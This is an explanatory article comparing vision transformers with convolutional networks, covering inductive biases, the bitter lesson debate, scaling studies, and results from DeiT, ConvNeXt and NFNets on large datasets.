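# Inductive bias versus scale: when vision transformers overtake convolutional networks

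## What a convolution assumes and what a vision transformer has to learn

Neural networks that recognise images come in two main designs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and networks of this kind dominated computer vision for almost a decade after 2012. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Google researchers adapted it in 2020 from the transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. Each convolutional layer has assumptions about images built in, while a vision transformer has few and must learn the rest from data. Vision transformers outperformed convolutional networks after training on very large image collections, but convolutional networks later matched them, so researchers still dispute how much these assumptions matter when data and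 computation are plentiful.

Such an assumption is called an inductive bias, or prior. It is built into a learning system and makes the system favour some solutions before it has seen any data. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) explain why a system needs one in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*. Many solutions often fit the same training data equally well, so something other than the data has to determine which one the system picks. Fitting a straight line to scattered points, for example, assumes that a line plus some noise produced them. An inductive bias often lets a system learn from fewer examples but makes it somewhat less flexible. They warn that a bias that does not match the data can constrain the system too much and hurt its performance.

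### What a 3×3 convolution fixes in advance

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers. To get the output at one pixel, a 3×3 convolution multiplies that pixel and its eight neighbours by nine weights, one for each position, then adds up the results and a constant.

Suppose that each row of the filter is (−1, 0, 1), that the constant is zero, and that every row of the image reads 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, dark on the left and bright on the right. The output at a pixel is the sum of the three values in the column to its right minus the sum of the three in the column to its left. For columns two to six this gives 0 3 3 0 0, so the filter responds only at the edge. If the image shifts one column to the right, each row reads 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 and the output becomes 0 0 3 3 0, the same response one column over.

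A convolutional layer assumes that nearby pixels should be combined first (locality) and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere (weight sharing). A fully connected layer assumes neither, because each of its outputs has a separate weight for every pixel. On a 224×224 image, a fully connected layer needs about 2.5 billion weights to map the 50,176 pixels to an output grid of the same size, while a 3×3 convolution needs nine weights and a constant. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, separates the two reductions for a 1000×1000 image. Weight sharing cuts 10^12 weights to about 4 million, and locality cuts those to nine. Real layers apply many filters but still have few parameters. For example, a 3×3 layer that turns a colour image into 64 output maps has 1,792 parameters at any image size.

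The shifted response in the example holds for every filter and every image. Write the output at position (i, j) as

$$H_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} K_{a,b}\,X_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

where X is the image, K the filter and u the constant. Shift the image by (v₁, v₂), and each X_{i+a, j+b} in the sum becomes X_{i−v₁+a, j−v₂+b}. The sum is now the old output at (i−v₁, j−v₂), so the whole output map has moved by the same amount as the image. This property is translation equivariance, and it follows from the fact that K does not depend on i or j. The textbook also proves the converse: a linear layer that is equivariant to every shift must share its weights. A classifier needs something further, invariance, since "cat" should be the answer wherever the cat sits. Averaging the last output maps over all positions is one way to get it.

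The proof assumes an infinite grid, but real images have borders. Convolutional networks also shrink their feature maps, often by keeping every second value, so a shift of one pixel can change which values are kept and cause a distortion called aliasing. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a 2023 finding by Gruver and colleagues that, because of aliasing, trained vision transformers can be more translation equivariant than convolutional networks. Whether an architecture assumes a property therefore does not determine whether the trained network has it.

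Wilson's main distinction is between hard and soft inductive biases. Convolution is the standard hard bias because it restricts a layer to local, position-independent solutions, however much data there is. A soft bias only prefers some solutions, and enough data can override it. In the experiments Wilson cites, networks with a soft preference for a symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in when the data had it exactly, and much better when the data had it only approximately or not at all. A hard assumption therefore hurts performance mainly where it is false. Convolution's assumptions are close to true for photographs, but not exactly true. For example, a single convolutional layer cannot use height in the frame to distinguish an eye near the top of a passport photo from a similar-looking nostril lower down.

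### How a vision transformer reads an image

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) kept the language transformer almost as it was and changed its input. They split a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. With three colour values per pixel, a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The same trained matrix turns each patch's list into a vector called a token, the counterpart of a word in a language model. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three main sizes, a token also has 768 entries.

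The network adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector for that place in the sequence. It also puts an extra token at the front, bringing the input to the first layer to 197 vectors, and uses that token's final state for classification.

Each layer has two parts. In self-attention, trained matrices compute three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer then calculates

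$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = A\,v$$

where z is the stack of tokens and D_h the length of a query. The entry A_ij measures how well token i's query matches token j's key, and the softmax scales each row to positive numbers that sum to one. Each token's output is thus a weighted average of the values of all tokens. The network computes these weights afresh for every image, whereas a convolution's nine weights stay fixed after training. ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, or heads, in parallel.

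The other part is a small fully connected network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to its input. ViT-Base has twelve layers and 86 million parameters.

Using patches as tokens reduces the computation attention needs. Attention compares every token with every other, which comes to fewer than 39,000 pairs for 197 tokens. If each pixel were a token, there would be about 2.5 billion pairs.

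Three assumptions about images remain in this design:

- Cutting into patches keeps neighbouring pixels together. Because all patches share one matrix, this step amounts to a 16×16 convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time.
- The MLP layers treat every patch identically and in isolation, so they are local and translation equivariant, at least for shifts by whole patches.
- When the network later handles larger images, engineers resize the position embeddings. A 384×384 image has 24×24 patches, so they interpolate the 14×14 grid of embeddings to fit, which presupposes knowing which patch lies next to which.

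A vision transformer drops the convolution's other assumptions. Attention spans the whole image from the first layer, with no built-in preference for near patches over far ones. Before training, the position embeddings hold no information about the patches' two-dimensional positions, so the model has to learn that, in a grid 14 patches wide, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested whether giving the model each patch's row and column would help. With only five labelled images per class, a ViT-Base reached 61.4% on ImageNet without position embeddings, 64.2% with ordinary learned ones and 64.0% with a version that encoded rows and columns. Encoding the layout by hand gained nothing over the ordinary embeddings because they had already learned it. Nearby patches had similar vectors, and the row and column structure was visible in them. Some early attention heads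 had also become local, while others took in most of the image. The local heads were less pronounced in hybrids, which put convolutional layers before the transformer layers. This suggests that local heads do the job of early convolutions, but that is an inference from attention patterns, and the researchers did not remove the heads to check it.

### Training, datasets and units

Engineers usually pre-train both kinds of network on a large general dataset, then replace the final classification layer and continue training on the target task, which is called fine-tuning. Few-shot linear evaluation tests a pre-trained network with less compute by freezing it and fitting only a linear classifier to its features, from perhaps five or ten labelled images per class. Accuracy after fine-tuning measures something different, since fine-tuning can repair poor features that a frozen network keeps. Few-shot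 scores are also sensitive to details of training. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling Vision Transformers* that a stronger penalty on the final layer's weights raised few-shot accuracy but lowered accuracy on the pre-training task.

Most of the evidence comes from five labelled datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) used the last and largest of these for the convolutional networks in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*.

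| Dataset | Images | Classes | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1,000 | public |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 21,000 | public |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 18,000 | private (Google) |
| JFT-3B | nearly 3 billion | about 30,000 | private (Google) |
| JFT-4B | roughly 4 billion | about 30,000 | private (Google) |

Outsiders cannot rerun the JFT experiments. The JFT versions are also not interchangeable. When Zhai and colleagues switched from JFT-300M to JFT-3B without scaling up anything else, ImageNet accuracy improved by about 1%, which is often more than the gap between the best networks.

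Researchers report training compute either in exaFLOPs (10^18 arithmetic operations) or as time on one core of a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest model took 4,262 exaFLOPs, or about 2,500 core-days (60,000 core-hours) on the third-generation chip. Smith and colleagues count in core-hours on the fourth generation, whose cores have roughly double the theoretical speed. But they estimate that a vision transformer that took 210,000 core-hours on the older chip would take 120,000 on the newer one, a factor of 1.75.

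### The bitter lesson and the place of convolution in it

Much of the argument over these results refers to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay that predates the vision transformer. Richard Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, building in what researchers know about a problem helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

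Older computer vision methods looked for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed image descriptors called SIFT features. Modern networks do far better, Sutton writes, with "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances" built in. Yet Sutton ends the essay by telling researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. Convolution is a simple way to think about space, and translation equivariance is a symmetry. The two passages are consistent if Sutton means a trend toward fewer assumptions, in which convolution assumed less than earlier methods and something else might assume less again, but the essay does not say this explicitly.

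The roboticist Rodney Brooks took up this example in his reply six days later, *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He objects that convolutional networks, which gave deep learning one of its most celebrated successes in image labelling, have a front end that humans designed so that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He argues that making a network learn this as well would be "pedantic to the extreme" and would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. The vision transformer's success after large pre-training showed that this forecast about computation was wrong. Brooks also argues, more convincingly, that removing human design from the network moves the human work into collecting and labelling huge training sets and choosing the architecture. JFT-3B, with its billions of images and a label hierarchy of some 30,000 entries, is a fair example of that work.

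The lesson is now often repeated, and a post from Brown University (2026) describes it as having been true in computer vision for some time. But people who cite it for image networks may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one doesn't always support the others.

The mildest claim is that priors become unnecessary with scale. A convolution builds in locality, so the network doesn't have to learn it from examples, but this advantage stops mattering once examples are abundant. If so, a vision transformer should catch up as the data grow, and equal performance at the largest scales would be enough to confirm the claim.

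A stronger claim is that priors become harmful with scale. Sutton makes it when he writes that built-in knowledge eventually "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". A hard constraint could cause this harm by excluding the best solution. If the claim is true, convolutional networks should fall behind equally well-trained vision transformers, and the gap should widen as scale increases. A tie would count against it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues make both the mild claim and the strong one when they conclude that on larger datasets learning the patterns from data is "sufficient, even beneficial".

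Smith and colleagues, whose networks are purely convolutional, also say that their work reinforces the bitter lesson. They mean that the choice among sound architectures matters little compared with data and compute. They call a model "sensibly designed" if it is expressive enough and its gradients, the signals that drive training, propagate stably through the layers. That definition is not specific to images, so networks with or without convolution can qualify. On this view, a vision transformer's lead over an old or badly trained convolutional network is weak evidence about convolution, and a prior could still be valuable where data are scarce.

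## The case that scale replaces built-in assumptions

The main evidence for this position is that the ranking of the two architectures changes with the amount of pre-training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that convolutional networks beat vision transformers when pre-trained on ImageNet alone, but that the transformers did better when pre-trained on much larger collections. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

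The convolutional networks were ResNets, the standard family at the time. ResNet152x2, for example, has 152 layers and twice the usual width. A transformer's name gives its size and patch width. ViT-L/16 is the Large model (307 million parameters) with 16-pixel patches, and ViT-B/32 is the Base model with 32-pixel patches. Larger patches mean fewer tokens, so ViT-B/32 needs much less compute than ViT-B/16.

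### More data reverses the ranking

In the first experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained transformers on three datasets, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. To improve performance on the smaller datasets, they tuned three forms of regularisation, which makes a network less likely to memorise its training images.

| Pre-training dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
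| ImageNet-21k (14 million) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M (303 million) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When pre-trained on ImageNet alone, the Large model did worse than the Base model despite having more than three times as many parameters. Moving from ImageNet-21k to JFT-300M added almost nothing to ViT-B/16's accuracy but about two points to ViT-L/16's. So extra data helped mainly when the model was big enough to use it.

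The datasets differ in their images and labels as well as their size, and the models trained on them for different lengths of time. ViT-L/16 made 14 passes (epochs) over JFT-300M, about 4.2 billion images counting repeats, while 300 epochs on ImageNet come to 0.4 billion. ViT-B/16 made only seven passes over JFT-300M, but ViT-L/16 had reached 86.3% after seven, so most of its lead over ViT-B/16 remains at equal training length.

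A second experiment removed differences in dataset content by training on random subsets of JFT-300M with 9, 30 and 90 million images, plus the full set. It used few-shot linear evaluation to compare networks that needed similar amounts of compute. ViT-B/32 was far behind ResNet50 at 9 million images but ahead from 90 million, and ViT-L/16 overtook ResNet152x2 in the same range. The crossover for these pairs lies between 9 and 90 million images. The ResNets also levelled off sooner, which is the closest this study comes to showing that convolution's assumptions do harm at scale.

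Here the researchers kept the same training settings at every dataset size and added no regularisation for the small subsets, because they wanted to measure the architectures themselves. They still kept the best validation score from each run. The transformers overfitted more than the ResNets on small subsets, so the lack of added regularisation probably hurt them more and moved the crossover point to a larger dataset size.

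### The same accuracy for less compute

ViT-L/16 also appeared to need far less compute than the best earlier ResNet. It reached 87.8% on ImageNet after 680 core-days of pre-training on JFT-300M, in a version fine-tuned at higher resolution. The ResNet, from a Google project called Big Transfer, took 9,900 core-days on the same dataset, about 15 times as many, to reach 87.5%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that the training schedule, the optimiser and other settings could account for part of the difference.

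They therefore trained seven ResNets, six transformers and five hybrids under more uniform conditions, all on JFT-300M. The transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy, though later work showed that these ResNets were weak baselines. The table lists ten of the 18 runs. ReaL is a cleaned-up set of labels for the ImageNet test images.

| Network | Type | Epochs | ExaFLOPs | ImageNet | ReaL |
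|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | transformer | 7 | 55 | 80.7% | 86.3% |
| ResNet101x1 | convolutional | 7 | 96 | 80.7% | 87.1% |
| ResNet50 + ViT-B/32 | hybrid | 7 | 106 | 84.9% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 7 | 224 | 84.2% | 88.9% |
| ResNet152x2 | convolutional | 7 | 563 | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 7 | 783 | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 14 | 1,567 | 87.1% | 90.0% |
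| ResNet50 + ViT-L/16 | hybrid | 14 | 1,668 | 87.1% | 89.8% |
| ResNet200x3 | convolutional | 14 | 3,306 | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | transformer | 14 | 4,262 | 88.1% | 90.4% |

ViT-L/16 reached about 87% accuracy with 1,567 exaFLOPs, while ResNet200x3 needed 3,306, or 2.1 times as much compute, to reach about the same accuracy. The ratio depends heavily on the test. On the average of ImageNet, two sets of small images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), pets and flowers, the seven-epoch ViT-L/16 matched ResNet200x3 at 95.1%, and the ResNet needed 4.2 times as much compute. Most of the advantage disappears on the ReaL labels, where ResNet152x2 scored slightly higher than the seven-epoch ViT-L/16 with 28% less compute.

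The hybrids are a better test of convolution itself, because they used the same training set-up as the transformers and differed mainly in having convolutional layers in front. Those layers helped a lot at small compute budgets, where a hybrid trained with 106 exaFLOPs beat a ViT-B/16 trained with 224. At around 1,600 exaFLOPs, the hybrid and the pure transformer tied at 87.1%. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since local processing might have helped at any size. The tie supports the claim that convolution's built-in assumption becomes unnecessary with scale, but not that it becomes harmful. The hybrids are a weak test of harm, though, because their later layers are free of convolution's constraints.

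### Learning locality from data

Transformers may be able to do without a built-in preference for nearby pixels because they could learn one during training. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) looked for this in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* For each attention head, they measured the distance from a patch to the patches it attends to. They weighted these distances by the attention weights and averaged them over 5,000 images. A head with a small average distance works locally, much like a convolution.

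After pre-training on JFT-300M, the lowest layers of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 had the mixture of local and global heads that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had noticed, and the highest layers had only global ones. After training on ImageNet alone, the same two models had no local heads in their lowest layers, and their accuracy was much lower. ViT-B/32 learned local heads even from ImageNet alone and performed about equally well with either dataset, which fits the association between local heads and accuracy in the larger models.

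The local heads also computed something similar to early convolutions. Raghu and colleagues compared groups of first-layer heads with the lower layers of a ResNet, measuring whether two layers represent the same images as similar. The similarity was highest for the most local heads and fell steadily as attention distance grew.

This mechanism is plausible, but the link between local heads and accuracy is a correlation across a few models. Another of their results suggests that the mechanism is incomplete. With only 3% of JFT-300M, about 9 million images, the lower layers of ViT-L/16 and ViT-B/32 already closely resembled those of models trained on the whole dataset, while the higher layers needed far more data. Yet ViT-B/32 was still far behind ResNet50 at that subset size. Early locality therefore seems to take fairly little data to learn, and much of the shortfall at that size probably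 comes from later layers.

If transformers with enough data learn to attend locally in their early layers, then convolution's assumption of locality is a good one that scale makes redundant. Those layers also contain global heads, which a 3×3 convolution cannot imitate, and the assumption would be harmful only if these heads improved accuracy. Raghu and colleagues showed that the global heads compute different features, but not that the features are better.

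### The crossover depends on the training recipe

The range of 9 to 90 million images depends on both the two architectures and how these researchers trained them. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues published DeiT (2020), a recipe for training vision transformers on ImageNet alone. It relies on heavy data augmentation, such as pasting part of one image into another and mixing the labels to match.

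*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (Candogan, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) lists DeiT's scores as 72.2% with 5 million parameters, 79.8% with 22 million and 81.8% with 86 million. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' experiments, ViT-B/16, which also has 86 million parameters, scored 77.9% when trained only on ImageNet and 84.2% after pretraining on JFT-300M. A better training recipe therefore raised the score by more than half as much as 300 million extra images did. The 22-million-parameter DeiT also scored higher than the paper's 25-million-parameter ResNet-50, which reached 76.2%, though better recipes raise ResNet scores too.

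Other changes to training also work. Xiangning Chen, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Boqing Gong (2021) made vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone competitive by using a sharpness-aware optimiser, which favours solutions whose error barely rises when the weights change slightly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gained two points for ViT-B/16 by first training it to predict the average colour of corrupted patches, and saw similar gains when this first stage used only ImageNet.

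These results weaken the claim that transformers need huge datasets, but they do not show that transformers can learn from little data without assumptions, because the training supplied assumptions that convolutional networks build into their architecture. Random cropping, for instance, teaches a network the invariance to shifts that convolution and pooling help to provide. One version of DeiT also uses distillation, in which the network learns partly from the predictions of an already trained teacher. *IBiT* (Giri, 2025) describes distillation as a way to introduce inductive biases through the teacher.

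### Adding spatial assumptions back

If scale replaces built-in assumptions, then adding such an assumption back into a vision transformer should help less as models and datasets grow. This test compares transformers only with other transformers, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the ResNet baselines.

Candogan and colleagues ran a version of it with a method they call VIOLIN. It multiplies each attention score, before the softmax, by a factor that shrinks with the distance between two patches:

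$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}} \odot M\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{c}\gamma_c^{\,|\pi_c(i)-\pi_c(j)|}$$

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and π_c(i) is the position of patch i along a path c that visits every patch once. With γ = 0.9, a path that puts two patches ten steps apart contributes a factor of 0.35. A single path can misrepresent distance, since a row-by-row scan puts vertical neighbours 14 steps apart, so VIOLIN averages over eight paths. The network learns each γ and the scale α. The bias is soft because the network can learn γ = 1, where the mask has no effect.

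In training from scratch on ImageNet, the gain was 0.8 points with 5 million parameters, 0.9 with 22 million and 0.1 with 86 million. The gain was smallest in the largest model, as predicted, but the first two figures overstate the mask's effect because those models also replaced the classification token with an average over all patches. Against baselines with the same averaging, the gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points. These runs also varied only model size, not the dataset, and even the 86-million-parameter model was much smaller than the Large model that failed to learn local heads from ImageNet.

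VIOLIN produced its largest gain where data were scarcest and the model's other built-in assumptions were weakest. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images, it raised the accuracy of a 5-million-parameter model from 60.8% to 68.0%. The model treated every pixel as a token, which removed the locality that patches provide.

Their fine-tuning results seem to show that a spatial prior remains useful in big models when the target task has little data. On 19 tasks with 1,000 training examples each, adding the mask to one family of pre-trained transformers raised average accuracy by 4.7 points at 22 million parameters, 3.3 at 86 million, 2.1 at 304 million and 1.6 at 632 million. In other families, the gain did not decline steadily with size.

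A control experiment in the appendix makes it doubtful that locality caused most of this improvement. On the eight tasks that depend most on spatial layout, VIOLIN raised an 86-million-parameter model from 57.0% to 61.9%. Masks built from random patch orders, which carry no information about which patches are neighbours, averaged 61.4% there, while a mask based on actual grid distance reached only 58.4%. Something else about the added mask, perhaps its extra adjustable scaling, may explain most of the gain in fine-tuning. But when trained from scratch with random orders, the model never reached a meaningful accuracy, so the ImageNet results are better evidence about spatial structure.

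Giri reports a bigger improvement from a related idea, a learned mask that starts out favouring nearby patches. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on ImageNet alone, reached 74.2% with the mask, against 72.2% for DeiT. But Giri also removed CutMix, the augmentation that pastes images together. With CutMix left in, the model scored 72.2%, only 0.7 points above Giri's own DeiT run. Giri did not test the model without the mask when CutMix was removed, so the mask's share of the remaining two points is unknown. It is also unknown whether the gain would shrink in larger models, because Giri tested only this size.

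### Vision transformers up to two billion parameters

Vision transformers also keep improving far beyond the sizes in the original study. Zhai and colleagues trained models with 5 million to almost 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images, with compute ranging from less than one core-day to more than 10,000. Their largest model, ViT-G/14, reached 90.45% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, a record at the time. In few-shot linear evaluation with ten images per class, it reached 84.9%, more than five points above the previous best vision transformer.

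Data and model size had to grow together, as in the earlier study. In ten-shot evaluation, increasing the pre-training set from 30 million to 3 billion images raised the best score of a 5.5-million-parameter model only from 51.6% to 52.1%. The same increase raised ViT-L/16's score from 72.2% to 81.5%. Training ViT-L/16 for ten times as many steps on the 30-million-image set lowered its score to 67.2%.

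Larger models also learned more from each image. The 5.5-million-parameter model had to process nearly 100 times as many images as ViT-L/16 to match its ten-shot accuracy, and about 20 times as many to match its accuracy after fine-tuning. This may be the best argument that scale replaces built-in assumptions, because the usual reason for building in an assumption is to learn from fewer examples, and here a larger model brought the same benefit without one. However, the counts include repeated images, so they measure how much training a model needs rather than how many different images. A large model may still need a large dataset to avoid overfitting.

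To describe the overall trend, Zhai and colleagues took the lowest error that any run achieved at each compute budget C and fitted a saturating power law:

$$E = a(C+d)^{-b} + c$$

- The constant a sets the level, meaning how high the curve sits above its floor.
- The exponent b is the slope. When C is much larger than d, doubling the compute multiplies the error above the floor by 2^(−b), whatever a is. If b were 0.5, quadrupling the compute would halve that part of the error.
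- The floor c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero partly because some ImageNet images have wrong or ambiguous labels.
- The shift d keeps the error finite at zero compute. Even a model that always guesses the most common class gets some images right, so very small models do better than a plain power law predicts.

The plain law E = aC^(−b) was enough for more than two orders of magnitude of compute in the middle of the range. The full form also fitted runs on the public ImageNet-21k, with 1 to 13 million images, so the trend is less likely to be specific to Google's private data. The fit was poorer on some other tests, including pet breed classification.

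Small gaps between strong models are hard to interpret when the models are close to a benchmark's error floor. On the ReaL labels, ViT-G/14 scored 90.8% and the older Big Transfer ResNet scored 90.5%, which Zhai and colleagues took as a sign that the benchmark was nearly saturated. On ObjectNet, a harder test of object recognition, ViT-G/14 scored 70.5% and the ResNet 58.7%. Neither gap can be attributed to architecture alone, because ViT-G/14 was pre-trained on about ten times as many images.

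Zhai and colleagues trained no convolutional networks. Their results show that a design with few image-specific assumptions can improve predictably over a very wide range of scales, but without a matching curve for convolutional networks, they don't show whether the two slopes differ. Zhai and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not hold beyond the scales they studied or for models other than vision transformers.

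## The case that well-trained convolutional networks keep pace

The ResNet design dates from 2015, and researchers were often still training it with methods nearly as old when vision transformers overtook it. Smith and colleagues object that many papers on vision transformers use such weak baselines, and that there is "surprisingly little evidence" for the common belief that transformers scale better. If they are right, part of the transformers' lead came from five years of progress in training methods that convolutional networks can also use.

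### Retraining a ResNet

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the ResNet-50 architecture and changed only how they trained it. With standard training, the network scores 76.1% on ImageNet. A 300-epoch recipe raised this to 79.8%, and a 600-epoch recipe raised it to 80.4%.

Much of the recipe came from DeiT, including the augmentations that mix images. Wightman and colleagues also changed the loss. If a training image mixes a dog and a car, the usual loss trains the network to split its probability between the two labels, while theirs trains it to predict that both are present. This change raised accuracy by about half a point.

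They then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. They searched for the best 300-epoch training recipe for each network, then trained both networks with both recipes.

| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network beats the other under the recipe tuned for it, so training both identically is not enough to make a comparison fair. Giving each network its own best recipe is more informative, and DeiT-S then leads by 0.5 points, down from 3.7 in the earlier published scores (79.8% for DeiT-S and 76.1% for ResNet-50). Training therefore explains most of the gap at this size, but perhaps not all of it. The remaining half point is probably more than luck, because repeating the ResNet-50 run with 100 random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points. DeiT-S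 also led under both recipes on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 test images.

A large gain in ImageNet accuracy can also bring little improvement on other datasets. When Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned the old ResNet-50 and the 600-epoch version on five of them, the new version scored at most 0.7 points higher, and no higher on the flowers dataset.

### Turning a ResNet into ConvNeXt

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture as well in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They started with a ResNet-50 and adopted design choices from the Swin Transformer one at a time, leaving out attention. Swin is a vision transformer that computes attention only within small windows and shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, contains only standard convolutional parts.

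| Change | ImageNet accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
| Modern training for 300 epochs | 78.8% |
| Different split of layers among the four stages | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into 4×4 patches | 79.5% |
| One spatial filter per channel, and 96 channels instead of 64 | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are four times wider in the middle | 80.6% |
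| Spatial filter moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
| 7×7 filters instead of 3×3 | 80.6% |
| One activation function per block | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the feature maps | 82.0% |

The Swin model with about the same compute as ConvNeXt scores 81.3%. Changes in training alone account for 2.7 of the 5.9 percentage points that separate ConvNeXt from the original ResNet-50.

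Most of the other changes have little to do with what a convolution assumes about images. The clearest exception is the larger filter, which loosens locality because each output now depends on 49 positions instead of nine. But its 0.7-point gain only made up for the loss from the previous step, although that step had also reduced the compute. Filters of 9×9 and 11×11 brought no further gain. If locality had held ResNets back, widening the filters should have helped more.

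Yann LeCun, who introduced convolutional networks in the 1980s, gave a similar list of what works in ConvNeXt in a LinkedIn post quoted by Analytics India Magazine. His list includes larger kernels, layer normalisation and a single non-linearity per block. But the measured gains were very uneven. Layer normalisation added 0.1 points, while the single non-linearity added 0.7.

Matching Swin is only limited evidence about built-in assumptions, because Swin's windows build locality back in. Liu and colleagues therefore made a version of ConvNeXt that keeps the same resolution throughout, as a plain vision transformer does. It scored 79.7% against the transformer's 79.8% at 22 million parameters, 82.0% against 81.8% at 87 million, and 82.6% for both at about 305 million. They took the transformer scores from other papers that used improved training, so neither side was poorly trained.

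With pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the largest ConvNeXt (350 million parameters) reached 87.8% accuracy. A ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters matched a well-trained ViT-L/16 at 86.8%, using 45 billion operations per image compared with the transformer's 191 billion. ImageNet-21k has 14 million images, which is near the bottom of the range in which transformers had overtaken ResNets, so convolutional networks could still fall behind when pre-trained on billions of images.

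### Convolutional networks on four billion images

Smith and colleagues tested that possibility with NFNets, a 2021 family of purely convolutional networks without normalisation layers. It was the last convolutional design to set an ImageNet record. The researchers kept the published architecture and training procedure and adjusted only simple settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs.

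They pre-trained networks of increasing depth and width on JFT-4B for a quarter of an epoch to eight epochs. Compute budgets ranged from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on fourth-generation TPUs. They measured each run's loss on 130,000 held-out images. The best losses fell along a straight line when they plotted loss against compute on logarithmic scales, which means the relationship is a power law. The line's steepness gives the exponent b, but they did not report its value.

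Along this line, the best model size and the best number of epochs grew at about the same rate, as other researchers had found for language transformers. Above roughly 5,000 core-hours, going through the dataset more than once gave better results. The best learning rate also changed predictably, staying near 1.6 for short runs and falling slowly for longer runs and larger models. So NFNets scale in the orderly way that people tend to associate with transformers.

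The researchers then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet for 50 epochs. The largest, NFNet-F7+, reached 90.3% after eight epochs of pre-training, and 90.4% with repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of the same image into a batch. Without extra data, the best NFNet had scored 86.8%.

Smith and colleagues used published results for the transformers. One was for SoViT-400m/14, from *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023), in which Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues worked out which depth and width make the best use of a given amount of compute.

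| Network | Pre-training data | Core-hours, TPU-v4 | Core-hours, TPU-v3 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | JFT-4B | 110,000 | 250,000 | 90.3% (90.4% with repeated augmentation) |
| ViT-g/14 | JFT-3B | 120,000 | 210,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | JFT-3B | 130,000 | 230,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | 280,000 | over 500,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that pre-trained vision transformers beat pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair evaluation.

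### How much the tie shows

The compute figures are rough. Smith and colleagues estimated the NFNets' hours "by eye" from typical training speeds. Their transformer figures are based on speed estimates from Lucas Beyer. He co-authored both the original vision transformer paper and the SoViT paper, and he commented on a draft, so these estimates are unlikely to be biased against transformers.

The choice of chip matters more. NFNets were designed to run well on the TPU-v4, where NFNet-F7+ needed about 8% less time than ViT-g/14. On the TPU-v3 it would have needed about 19% more. (The paper gives "250 TPU-v3 core hours" for NFNet-F7+, but this must mean 250,000, since the same run took 110,000 hours on the faster chip.) It is fair to call the two networks' compute comparable, but which one is more efficient depends on the hardware.

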